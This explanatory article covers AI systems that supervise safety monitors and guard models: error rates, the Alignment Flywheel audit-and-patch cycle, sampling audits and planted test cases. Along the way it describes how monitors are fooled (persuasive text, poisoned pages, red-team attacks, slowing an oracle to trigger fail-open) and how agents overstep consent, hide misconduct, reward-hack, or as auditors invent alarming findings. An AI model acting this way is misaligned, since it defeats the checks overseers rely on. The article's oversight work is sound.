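# Supervising an AI safety component with another AI system: audits, checks triggered by uncertainty, and how far the supervisor can be trusted

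## What does it mean to supervise a safety component?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or pays invoices through tool calls, which are requests that other software carries out. Training makes agents refuse many harmful requests, but not reliably enough for developers to depend on training alone. Many developers therefore add a second system, the safety component, to judge the agent's proposed actions before they happen. It is also called a guard model, monitor, classifier, guardrail or safety oracle.

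Safety components mistakenly let some harmful actions through and stop some harmless ones. Supervising a safety component means checking its verdicts from outside, finding where they are wrong, calling for a further check where they are uncertain, and correcting the component. People can do all of this, but increasingly another AI system does part of it, and someone then has to decide how far to trust that system.

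### The layers

The agent proposes an action, and the safety component judges it. The supervisor audits, corrects or overrules those judgements. A fourth part, the enforcement layer, is ordinary code that turns the component's output into one of four outcomes: allow, block, revise or escalate. Escalating a case means passing it to a further check, where a person or stronger model, called the reviewer, decides it.

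*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) keeps all policy out of the safety component. The component returns scores, and the enforcement layer holds the rules for acting on them. Given the same doubtful score, the enforcement layer might stop an irreversible action but let a minor one run and log it. The separation also helps show what to fix after a failure. If a dangerous action got through because the component scored it as harmless, the component needs correcting. If the component scored it as risky but the cut-off was too high, only the cut-off needs to change.

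A safety component supervises an agent by deciding whether each call the agent makes is dangerous. Supervising the component means deciding whether those verdicts were right and, more usefully, on which sorts of call they tend to be wrong. OpenAI does both with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety component called Auto-review, a separate agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the closed-off area in which it normally works. The roles are separate because developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. OpenAI's staff supervise Auto-review by tracking how often users override it and by attacking it on purpose. Those attacks found cases where Auto-review approved commands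 it should have refused.

A supervisor also has to look for cases where the component gave no verdict. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached Auto-review. An audit of Auto-review's verdicts would cover only the other 720.

Where the component ends and the supervisor begins is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with human quality control, which a manager can describe as two parts or as one system that includes a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case in the company's coding agent. A fast filter answers yes or no to each call, and a slower pass, which reasons in writing, rechecks the calls the filter flagged. Anthropic counts the pair as one classifier, but one could also call the second pass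 a supervisor of the first. Either description works if any error rate is labeled as belonging to the filter or to the pair, since the two rates can differ widely. On real traffic, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless calls, and the pair stopped 0.4%.

### Kinds of component and what they return

The simplest safety component is a formal rule. Claude Code, for example, has a fixed list of tools, such as file reads and text search, that run without a model judging them. A rule returns yes or no, gives the same answer every time and doesn't report uncertainty. Unlike the other kinds of safety component, it can't be persuaded. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors on payment approvals. Persuasive text got several of the language models to block correct payments, but it cannot influence the rule engine that was also tested, which compares the fields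 of a payment with records. However, a rule only covers cases that someone has foreseen and written down.

A trained classifier learns the distinction from examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team further trained general language models on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. The resulting models return "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", with a category of harm such as violence or self-harm. Such classifiers can hardly report a danger for which they have no category. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that the guard models in its tests had no category for failures due to prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material the agent reads.

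Developers can skip the training and write instructions for an off-the-shelf model instead. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, a small model receives one message or tool call at a time and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1 with a short justification. By default, the enforcement code blocks anything that scores 0.5 or above. The prompted monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) checks another model's reasoning step by step and returns a safety flag, the type and location of the error, the monitor's confidence and an explanation. This gives a supervisor more information, but the supervisor can't tell how reliable the stated confidence is until someone compares it with results.

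A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the agent's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The model computes them anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their best probes roughly matched prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe outputs a single score without reasons. Probes are also brittle in ways a supervisor needs to know about. For example, existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

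The last kind is the learned safety oracle, which returns a score through a fixed interface, usually with its prediction uncertainty, an estimate of how unsure it is about the case. Malomgré and Simoens add a second number from the supervisor, the audit coverage uncertainty, which estimates how little anyone has checked this kind of case from outside. This second number can be high even when the prediction uncertainty is low. In their running example, a hospital's assistant drafts a reply to a patient who reports a possible side effect. The oracle might score the draft as safe with low prediction uncertainty, but the enforcement layer would still hold it back because the hospital has hardly verified advice of that kind.

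A component's inputs matter as much as its outputs. *ORBIT*'s monitor receives no history, so it cannot notice an attack spread over several innocent-looking steps. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input, so that the agent cannot argue for its action and a poisoned web page cannot reach the classifier. But this also removes context, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

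### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls a month, of which 1,000 are unsafe. Its safety component, a classifier, blocks 900 of the unsafe calls and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe calls | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All calls | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all calls that are unsafe, here 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of unsafe calls that the classifier lets through: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe calls that it flags, here 1%. (Much of the literature says false-negative rate and false-positive rate for these two, and "recall" for the share of unsafe calls caught.)

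These rates are misleading without the base rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 900 of the 10,890 blocks are correct, about one in twelve, because 1% of the many safe calls is far more than 90% of the few unsafe ones. Accuracy is even more misleading, since a component that allowed every call would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.99% for the classifier.

The supervisor starts with only the bottom row of this table, which shows 10,890 calls blocked and 989,110 allowed. It has to work out the two rows above. The allowed column is harder, because only about one call in 9,900 there is unsafe.

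Anthropic reports that its two-stage classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. Its miss rate was 17% on actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, but there were only 52 of these, so it missed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

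Most components can trade one kind of error for the other. Lowering the threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts as unsafe, means fewer misses and more false alarms. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The model is otherwise the same. The Qwen team measured the largest version with F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both kinds of error. On Aegis, a public set of prompts, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. On another public set, OpenAI's moderation set, strict mode scored 68.8 and loose mode 81.3. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. A supervisor therefore cannot count errors until someone has decided which policy the component is supposed to apply.

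A component is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives each of 10,000 calls a 2% chance of being unsafe, about 200 of them will be unsafe. A score between 0 and 1 is not automatically a calibrated probability, so *ORBIT*'s cut-off of 0.5 need not mean even odds. Calibration is also not enough by itself. In the invented example, a classifier that gave every call a 0.1% chance of being unsafe would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for picking out the unsafe calls.

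### Before, after and at the update

A supervisor can step in before an action runs, reviewing each case while the agent waits. Only a correction at this stage can prevent harm in the case that prompted it. In the combined system of Kramár and colleagues, a probe's score settles the case when it is very high or very low, and a larger model decides the cases in between, about 8% of the total in one configuration.

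Audits done afterwards are slower and can consider more information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an audit from May and June 2026 in which a model re-graded past sessions for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of sessions in which the classifier approved actions, compared with 6.3% of those in which people did. But the audit covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, so it could not find harm that the pipeline had missed, and the grades are a model's judgements. Audits also depend on records. *ORBIT* logs every score, which lets researchers work out later what a different threshold would have blocked.

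An audit doesn't prevent failures by itself. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which reviews afterwards or sets policy, and they argue that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. For a safety component, that usually means updating it with new training data, new instructions, a new rule or a different threshold. This is the supervisor's third opportunity, and it needs care because fixing one problem can cause another. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier and shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all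 the attacks, shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The update was a clear improvement, but the new misses could be found only by re-testing attacks that the old version had caught.

### Why use an AI supervisor, and what could be wrong with it

The first reason is volume. At one minute per call, a person could read the 10,890 blocked calls of the invented example in about a month of full-time work. Reading the 989,110 allowed calls, which include every one that should have been blocked, would take about a hundred people working full-time for a month. The other reason is speed. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional monitoring will work on agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale, and Manheim and Homewood note that some systems run too fast for a person to step in.

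People also stop paying attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests. It then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so the gap between people and the classifier may be smaller elsewhere. The testers were also judging an agent's actions rather than auditing a classifier. But an auditor of allowed calls sees even longer runs of harmless cases, so their attention probably wouldn't hold up better.

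The AI supervisor can also be wrong, and its role does not make it more accurate than the classifier. Suppose, in the invented example, that a supervisor rereads every allowed call and has the same error rates as the classifier. It finds 90 of the 100 unsafe calls but also flags about 9,890 safe ones. Someone must then sort the true flags from the false, and they can make mistakes too, which raises the old question of who guards the guardians.

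The supervisor's errors may also not be independent of the component's. The figure of 90 depends on the assumption that a call that fooled the classifier is no more likely than any other unsafe call to fool the supervisor. Zanolini points out that monitors built on the same model, or reading the same poisoned document, may fail together. A supervisor that tends to miss the same calls as the classifier could miss most or all of the 100 calls, and its report for the month would then look just like that of a good supervisor checking a classifier that had missed nothing.

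## How would a supervising system run a safety oracle from day to day?

The most detailed answer so far is the Alignment Flywheel. Malomgré and Simoens (2026) sketched it in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a cycle of automated audits and repairs, with people in the loop, around a separately trained reward model (a function that scores behaviour). In March 2026 they published a full specification, and a later revision added working code and two demonstrations. The supervisor looks for mistakes in the oracle's verdicts, confirms them, corrects the oracle and starts again.

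The design depends on an idea that Malomgré and Simoens call patch locality. When an agent proposes something unsafe, its developer could retrain it, but retraining is expensive and can change behaviour that was fine before. Malomgré and Simoens instead leave the agent unchanged and send the oracle a small update aimed at one kind of mistake. They claim this works for many failures, but not all. The agent may keep proposing the same unsafe action, so safety depends on the oracle catching it each time.

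### What the oracle returns

The enforcement layer sends the oracle a proposed action with its context, such as a draft reply to a patient and the medical records it is based on. The layer can request any of the signals below. The values come from the patient portal, a simulated hospital website that is one of the two demonstrations.

| Signal | Who supplies it | Value in the patient portal |
|---|---|---|
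| Safety score, $s$ | The oracle | Below 0.4 counts as unsafe |
| Prediction uncertainty, $u$ | The oracle | Starts at 0.15 and rises with weak evidence, urgency or medication content |
| Threshold for $u$ | The oracle's vendor | 0.20 for urgent cases, 0.30 for semi-urgent, 0.50 for routine |
| Audit coverage uncertainty, $u_a$ | The supervisor | 0.85 for a class of case that nobody has audited, 0.15 for an audited one |
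| Threshold for $u_a$ | The supervisor | 0.6 |
| Version number | The release system | Increases when an update changes the oracle |

Malomgré and Simoens assume that the oracle may come from an outside vendor, which cannot be expected to follow each hospital's rules. The supervisor therefore keeps the hospital's policy as a list of written norms, each with a severity, and uses the list to judge the oracle's verdicts.

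In this arrangement, the vendor sets the threshold above which its own product counts as too uncertain, which looks risky. A vendor who wanted fewer interruptions for customers could set it high, and more of the oracle's doubtful verdicts would then pass as confident ones. The supervisor can change thresholds in an update, but only if someone notices that the vendor's choice was bad.

The audit coverage uncertainty is cruder than its name suggests, at least in the portal. The supervisor sorts cases into classes by subject, quality of evidence and urgency, for example "medication, conflicting evidence, routine". It then sets the uncertainty to 0.15 if the class is on its list of audited classes and 0.85 if it isn't. The number doesn't reflect how many cases the auditors examined or how many of the oracle's verdicts they found to be wrong.

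### Turning the signals into a decision

Malomgré and Simoens give a simple policy for the enforcement layer:

| Signals | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $u$ or $u_a$ at or above its threshold | Hold the action and send the case for verification |
| Both below their thresholds, $s$ unsafe | Block |
| Both below their thresholds, $s$ safe | Allow, and perhaps audit later |

The enforcement layer checks both uncertainties against thresholds before it uses the score. The right thresholds depend on how much effort a further check takes compared with the harm a mistake would do. A case also goes to the auditors if the agent keeps revising a blocked proposal without success, or if monitoring detects something unusual, such as a sudden rise in blocks.

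Applied strictly, this policy would stop every routine message of an unaudited kind on the first day. The medical demonstrations therefore use a looser version, in which high audit coverage uncertainty holds a draft back only if the evidence is weak and the safety score is below 0.85. This makes the portal usable, but it weakens the outside check that audit coverage uncertainty was supposed to provide against an oracle's confident mistakes. If an oracle wrongly gives a draft a safety score of 0.9 with low prediction uncertainty, the draft goes out even when nobody has audited that kind of advice.

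The oracle may also fail to answer in time. For high-risk actions, such as irreversible ones, the enforcement layer then fails closed, blocking the action and opening a priority audit case. For lower-risk actions it may fail open, letting the action run, provided that it logs and escalates the case. If the oracle keeps timing out, a circuit breaker stops the system from waiting for it and puts the whole deployment into a reduced mode. Failing open keeps minor work moving, but it also gives an attacker a reason to slow the oracle down, because any action the operator has wrongly classed as low-risk would then run without a verdict.

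### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Several teams share the supervisor's work, and each can consist of AI agents, people or both. Malomgré and Simoens follow one case from the patient portal through the teams.

The red team searches for unsafe proposals that the oracle would let through. In this example, it invents a patient who asks about stopping warfarin, a blood thinner. The draft reply suggests that the patient could switch to another drug. The evidence is conflicting, and a nurse, not a doctor, would review the draft. The red team files the draft as a candidate flaw, along with the oracle's signals and version number, so that others can reproduce the verdict.

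The candidate joins the verification queue, which a triage agent puts in order. The verification team then compares each case with the written norms. One norm forbids phrases about changing medication unless the evidence supports the change. The draft contains the words "stop taking" and the evidence doesn't support that change, so the team records a verified breach. Code can check a norm this simple. Where a norm calls for judgement, the team passes the case to a human reviewer or to a language model acting as a judge.

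Automated red teams can produce candidate breaches much faster than anyone can repair them. A second round of triage therefore groups similar breaches and picks a few varied examples from each group. The refinement team, which writes the repairs, then gets one job per group and doesn't have to read hundreds of near-copies.

For the warfarin case, the update has three parts:

- The phrase "stop taking" goes on the oracle's block list.
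- Medication drafts with weak evidence must go to a doctor from now on, or the oracle scores them as unsafe.
- The supervisor marks the class "medication, conflicting evidence, routine" as audited.

Before release, the refinement team runs the patched oracle on a regression suite, a stored set of cases that the update must not break. If the oracle passes, a person signs the update cryptographically. The signed update links to the breaches that prompted it, the test results and the version it replaces. An installation accepts the update only if the signature is valid and the update follows from a permitted version. These checks stop an attacker from installing a forged update or restoring an old, weaker oracle. The release manager sends the update to a few installations first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, the release manager orders the installations to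 roll back to the previous permitted version.

Meanwhile, a blue team watches the live system for drift, meaning gradual change in the cases or the oracle's verdicts, and tells the red team where to search next. It also tracks how many confirmed breaches each red-team method finds, so that people can retire methods that have stopped working.

All the teams write to one append-only record, so they can add entries but not change or delete them. To find out why the portal blocked a message, an engineer can follow the links back from the decision to the oracle's version, the update, the breach and the norm. In low-risk settings, Malomgré and Simoens would automate most verification and repair and leave people to adjust the norms and thresholds. In high-risk settings, they would have a person approve breaches, updates or releases.

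### Why confident "safe" verdicts come first

The enforcement layer already holds back cases on which the oracle is unsure, so a mistake on one of them only causes a delay and takes some of a reviewer's time. The layer doesn't check confident "safe" verdicts any further, so if one is wrong, the unsafe action happens. The supervisor therefore has reason to check these verdicts even if such mistakes are rare. Later evidence will bear on how often oracles make them.

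The triage agent therefore ranks candidates by how far the oracle's uncertainty lies below its threshold. Malomgré and Simoens call this the dangerous-certainty margin. They use it again to decide which group of confirmed breaches deserves repair first:

$$\text{priority} = \sum_{\text{breaches}} \text{severity} \times \max(0,\ u_{\text{thresh}} - u) \times \text{novelty}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and two confirmed breaches have equal severity and novelty. If the oracle's uncertainty was 0.05 on one and 0.45 on the other, their margins below the threshold are 0.45 and 0.05, so the more confident mistake counts nine times as much as the other.

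This ranking is useful for finding where the oracle's uncertainty estimates are most misleading, but less useful for preventing harm. Both values are below the threshold, so the enforcement layer would have allowed both actions, and the patients would have been equally badly off. An operator who cared mainly about harm might rank all the breaches that the enforcement layer would have allowed by their severity and how often such cases occur, regardless of these values.

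The red team submits a confident "safe" verdict to the queue only if its own heuristic suspects a violation. A mistake that looks harmless to both the oracle and the red team therefore never reaches the queue, however well the triage agent sorts it. A random sample of allowed actions would include some of these mistakes.

Neither demonstration tested the formula. The spatial demonstration sorted flaws by distance, and the portal sorted them by category, with missed emergencies at the top.

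### Repairing a learned oracle on a grid

In the first demonstration, the oracle scored positions in a three-dimensional cube. It learned to do this from an expert's path through the cube and should give high scores to positions near that path. It also gave high scores to many positions far from the path, although nothing the expert did supported those scores.

Malomgré and Simoens divided the cube into 8,000 cells. A cell counted as accepted if it scored above 0.005 and lay within 0.34 of the expert's path, and as flawed if it scored above 0.005 but lay further away. At the start, 783 cells were accepted and 4,927 were flawed. The remaining 2,290 already scored close to zero and needed no repair.

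Each patch lowers the oracle's scores around one point, strongly at the centre and less with distance. A wide patch repairs more flawed cells at once but may also spoil accepted ones. The planning program therefore chooses the width separately for each patch. For a flaw 0.72 from the expert's path, it subtracts 0.34 and halves the result, which gives a width of 0.19. It then checks the nearest accepted cell, 0.68 away. The patch follows a bell curve, so it lowers the score there by

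$$e^{-0.68^2/(2 \times 0.19^2)} \approx 0.002.$$

The planner allows a batch of patches to lower any accepted cell's score by at most 0.10, so this patch passes easily. The planner shrinks or rejects patches closer to the path.

After 12 rounds no flawed cells remained, and all 783 accepted cells were still accepted. A simpler baseline with patches of one fixed width also kept the accepted cells, but it had not removed all the flaws after 25 rounds. This is good evidence that many small patches can correct a learned oracle on a grid without retraining it. The size of the advantage over the baseline is less certain. The baseline ran on slightly different data and placed at most 60 patches a round, while the log of the adaptive run shows up to 90. The log also totals 739 patches over 12 rounds, but Malomgré and Simoens's comparison with the baseline lists 834 patches over 16 rounds.

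"Kept" is also a weak condition, because a cell still counts as kept if its score falls to 0.01. Given how Malomgré and Simoens prepared the scores, every accepted cell started above 0.86. The limit of 0.10 applies to each batch separately, so several batches together could lower one cell's score by much more than that. The count of 783 out of 783 shows that no accepted cell lost its whole score, but some could have lost most of it.

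The bigger problem is that the verification step could never reject a reported flaw. The red team reported a cell if it scored above the floor and lay more than 0.34 from the path, and the verification team confirmed the flaw by checking the same distance again. In a real deployment, the hard part is deciding whether a suspicious case really is a violation, but here a single distance settled that in advance. The results also cover only the sampled cells, and Malomgré and Simoens say the check is no guarantee about the space between those cells.

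### Fifteen messages to a hospital

The patient portal runs the whole loop, including the enforcement layer, on 15 invented cases. Six are routine, such as refills and appointments. Three contain unsafe medication advice, and three interpret lab results without enough evidence. The last three are borderline drafts that the assistant had already routed to a clinician. The oracle is a hand-written formula that adds up penalties for medication words, signs of urgency, weak evidence and sending a draft to someone too junior.

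| Updates installed | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| One | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Two | 9 | 6 | 0 |

By the end, the system blocked all six unsafe drafts and allowed the six routine and three borderline ones. Two more medical demonstrations, one with a simpler oracle and one with a more complex oracle and 18 cases, also reached zero escalations after two updates. So the software works from end to end and can run different oracles without any change to the agent.

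However, in the 15 test cases, the portal's oracle made none of the dangerous errors that the pipeline is meant to find, in which it confidently labels an unsafe draft "safe". Before any update, the enforcement layer already allowed only the six routine messages and held back every unsafe draft. The two updates usefully spared reviewers nine cases, but they prevented no unsafe messages in the test set.

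A fall in escalations may mean that the oracle has become better at telling safe drafts from unsafe ones, or only that it has become more confident. The warfarin update shows how easily the second can happen. After the update, any draft that contains "stop taking" gets a safety score of 0 and a prediction uncertainty of 0.05, so the enforcement layer blocks it without escalating it. This would block even "Do not stop taking warfarin before you have spoken to your doctor", which is the advice the patient needs. The norm forbade such phrases only when the evidence was weak, but the patch applies regardless of the evidence. Rerunning the 15 cases wouldn't reveal the error, because none of the six routine cases is about stopping a drug. The red team wouldn't look for it either, because it looks only for unsafe drafts that get through, though the blue team might notice a rise in blocks.

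The third part of the update has a similar weakness. The supervisor examined one invented draft, found a violation, and marked the whole class of routine medication cases with conflicting evidence as audited. This lowered audit coverage uncertainty for every case in the class from 0.85 to 0.15. Finding a violation is a reason to examine more cases of the same kind, but the update weakens the signal that would trigger those checks. The other two parts of the update still catch some bad drafts in the class.

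Malomgré and Simoens claim that the roles, records and updates work together under controlled conditions in both demonstrations. They do not claim production safety or clinical validity. The workshop version of their paper leaves calibrated uncertainty, guarantees about patches and the cost of human review to future work. Some of the release machinery also remains largely untested. The sample update has the words "regression-verified" in place of a cryptographic signature, and the reported results include only updates from one version to the next, with no rollback.

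### If the verification team or the norms are wrong

Everything after the verification queue depends on the verification team's judgement. If the team clears an unsafe draft, the system logs the case as a "defended trace", recording that the attack failed. Red teams read these entries to save time by not repeating failed attacks, so a mistaken entry steers their later searches away from a real flaw.

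The blue team's statistics can make this worse, because they measure a red-team method by how many of its breaches the verification team confirms. If a method became very good at finding drafts that are dangerous in a way the verification team doesn't recognise, it would have no confirmed breaches and would look like a method to retire. A weak verifier therefore misses flaws and can also cause the methods that find them to be dropped.

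If the verification team wrongly labels a safe draft unsafe, the mistake is easier to notice, because users complain about blocked messages and the resulting patch may fail a similar case in the regression suite. But the suite can only catch mistakes that its cases cover, and its stored verdicts may contain the same mistake if they came from the same verification team, so wrong audit labels can still lead to patches.

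The norms can fail even when the verification team applies them perfectly. If a hospital has no norm about dangerous combinations of drugs, a draft that recommends one breaks no rule. The verification team would correctly report no violation, and the patient would still be in danger. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that both the norms and the program that checks them may be incomplete, cover only one domain or take a lot of resources to run. They propose to keep repeating the cycle. That works for gaps that somebody eventually notices, for instance when a doctor reports that a patient was harmed, but repeating the cycle with the same norms and verifier would not reveal such a gap.

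A signature shows who approved an update and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against attackers, but a hospital can still sign and distribute a mistake. The oracle's signals don't help with such mistakes either, because none of them measures how often the verification team is wrong. Audit coverage uncertainty, for example, falls when the supervisor registers an audit, even if the audit was poor.

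The append-only record does make these errors easier to repair once someone has found them. The system stores cleared cases with the oracle's signals, so a hospital that adds a norm about drug combinations could judge them all again. It could also give a random sample of cleared cases to a doctor who has not seen the first verdict. Both steps could use the existing system, but they would need reviewers with enough time and a source of judgement independent of the verification team.

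### Receipts and challenges

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a different design, which puts more weight on proving what the agent did. It begins with a file that lists the agent's task, what it may do and what it must avoid. Every tool call then passes through a wrapper that produces a signed receipt with the tool's name, the time, and a hash of the inputs and of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if anyone alters the data.

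Small "audit agents" read the receipts while the agent works. They compute an alignment score from fixed rules, a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its task. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can challenge the agent to explain what it did and why. Another part of the system can cut off the agent's tools, pause it or switch it to a safe mode.

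Despite their name, the audit agents act as a safety component. They judge the agent, and the design has no further layer to look for their mistakes, whereas the Flywheel has a red team that looks for the oracle's. Gupta adds better evidence than the Flywheel's decision record, which describes the action the agent proposed and what the enforcement layer decided. A receipt describes the call the tool carried out, and an auditor needs this to check whether the call matched the proposed action.

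Receipts don't show whether the call was a good idea, though, and challenges are even weaker evidence. The system signs the agent's explanation, which records what the agent said and when, but doesn't show that the explanation is true. Auditors can catch the agent if its account contradicts the receipts, but it is harder to catch if it describes the call correctly and gives a false reason for it. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier for a related reason.

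Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes, with agents built on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The audit agents took 11.9 seconds on average to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor, and their false-alarm rate was 9%, compared with 12% for the monitor. These figures need some caution because Gupta's text and tables are inconsistent. The text gives a false-alarm rate under 7% and a 12.4% gain in detection speed, while the times in the table imply a gain of about 45%.

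Gupta also argues that a varied group of auditors has fewer shared blind spots, but doesn't report how often the rules, the classifier and the comparison miss the same violation, or a miss rate for the whole group. An average detection time covers only the violations that the audit agents detected, so a violation they never noticed could leave all of these results unchanged.

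## How can a supervisor measure a safety classifier's errors?

A classifier's false alarms are among the calls it blocks, and its misses are among the calls it allows. The blocked calls are much easier to audit. If the supervisor randomly samples 500 of the 10,890 blocked calls in the invented example and labels each one correctly, it will find about 459 false alarms. That puts the false-alarm rate between roughly 0.97% and 1.03%.

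Nobody complains about a miss until it does visible damage. The 100 misses in the example are among 989,110 allowed calls, which nobody has a particular reason to read.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the supervisor now draws 3,000 allowed calls at random and again labels every one correctly. On average it will find 0.3 misses. The chance that it finds none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{989{,}110}\right)^{3000} \approx e^{-0.303} \approx 0.74,$$

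so the audit comes back clean about three times in four.

When an audit finds no unsafe calls, the rule of three from statistics gives an upper bound on the share $r$ of allowed calls that are unsafe. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen allowed calls are all safe is about $e^{-nr}$, which falls to 5% when $nr$ is about 3. If all $n$ calls are safe, the supervisor can therefore be 95% confident that $r is no higher than about $3/n$.

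For a clean audit of 3,000 calls, the limit is 0.1% of the allowed calls, or 989 calls. The classifier caught 900 unsafe calls, so at the limit it would have missed 989 out of 1,889, or about half. A clean audit of this size therefore can't distinguish the actual classifier, which misses 10% of unsafe calls, from one that misses half of them.

Larger audits improve the estimate of the miss rate only slowly. To show that the classifier misses at most 20% of unsafe calls, the supervisor would need to read about 13,200 calls in a row without finding a miss. It would get such a run only about one time in four, even though the true miss rate is half that limit. It would have to read about 247,000 calls to find 25 misses, and the estimate would still be uncertain by about 40% either way.

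All of this assumes that the labels are perfect and the sample is random. If the agent might hide misconduct, the sample must also be unpredictable. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that rare audits can deter an agent if it can't learn in advance what will be audited and can't erase the evidence.

### Reading the riskier calls more often

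The supervisor can find more misses with the same effort if it knows where they are likely to be. Suppose 20,000 of the allowed calls scored just below the classifier's threshold, and these calls contain 80 of the 100 misses. If the supervisor reads a random 2,000 of these calls and a random 1,000 of the other 969,110, it can expect to find about eight misses, compared with 0.3 if it read 3,000 chosen at random from all the allowed calls.

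The sample's rate of eight misses in 3,000 calls would badly overstate the overall miss rate, so the supervisor has to weight each miss by the number of calls it represents. It read one in ten of the borderline calls and one in 969 of the others, so a borderline miss counts as ten and any other miss counts as 969. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026) applies it to simulated epidemics, where health officials test a designed sample of the population and also have to correct for errors in the tests.

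The reweighted estimate is right on average but unreliable in any single month. About 98% of the time, the supervisor finds no misses among the ordinary calls it samples, and the estimate is about 80. The other 2% of the time, it finds one, and the estimate exceeds 1,000. The rule of three also gives a weaker guarantee than before. A sample of 1,000 ordinary calls with no misses is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.3%, or about 2,900 misses. Risk-weighted sampling is therefore good for finding misses that need repair, but it can be worse for ruling out a large number of misses among ordinary calls.

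This method also depends on a risk signal that makes the classifier's misses more likely to be selected. If the classifier gave most of its misses a confident "safe" score, sampling by score would make the supervisor less likely to check them. The supervisor could use other signals, such as whether the action is irreversible. Whichever signal it uses, every call needs some chance of selection, and the supervisor has to record that chance to weight the results correctly.

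### Planting cases with known answers

The supervisor can also make its own test cases instead of searching for rare misses. It sends the classifier 100 calls known to be unsafe and counts how many the classifier approves, while keeping all of them from running. If the classifier approves ten, its miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%. The base rate doesn't matter because the supervisor chose how many unsafe calls to include.

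The supervisor can then estimate the number of real misses. Its audit of the blocked calls showed that the classifier caught about 900 unsafe ones. If these were 90% of all unsafe calls, there were 1,000 in total and the classifier missed 100. A miss rate of 5% to 18% would mean about 50 to 200 misses. The random audit of 3,000 calls could not rule out as many as 989.

This gain depends entirely on the assumption that the planted calls are as hard to catch as the real ones. People who write test cases tend to pick clear examples. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with paid testers and 17% of real cases of overstepping, though with only 52 real cases the difference could be chance.

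*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how easily constructed tests can be told apart from real use. It uses Petri, a tool in which one model tests another over a conversation. In audits for reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task), the transcripts had a "realism win rate" of only 4.6% against real deployment. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised it to 32.8%. The extra realism didn't significantly change how often the tested models cheated, so an artificial test can still give a useful answer. But that finding is about how agents behave, and planted calls may still be easier for a classifier to judge than real ones for some accidental reason, such as the way their author phrases them.

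The supervisor should plant harmless cases too, particularly if it uses the test to judge an auditor, because an auditor that flags everything gets a perfect score on a test with only unsafe cases. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training AI auditors to investigate models with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. Under the early reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang later changed the reward to a comparison between two investigations, and found that to keep false positives low they also had to mix in models with nothing planted.

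### How accurate are AI auditors?

People can label a few thousand calls, but an AI supervisor could label all 989,110. It will mislabel some, so its error rates have to be measured on calls whose correct labels are already known.

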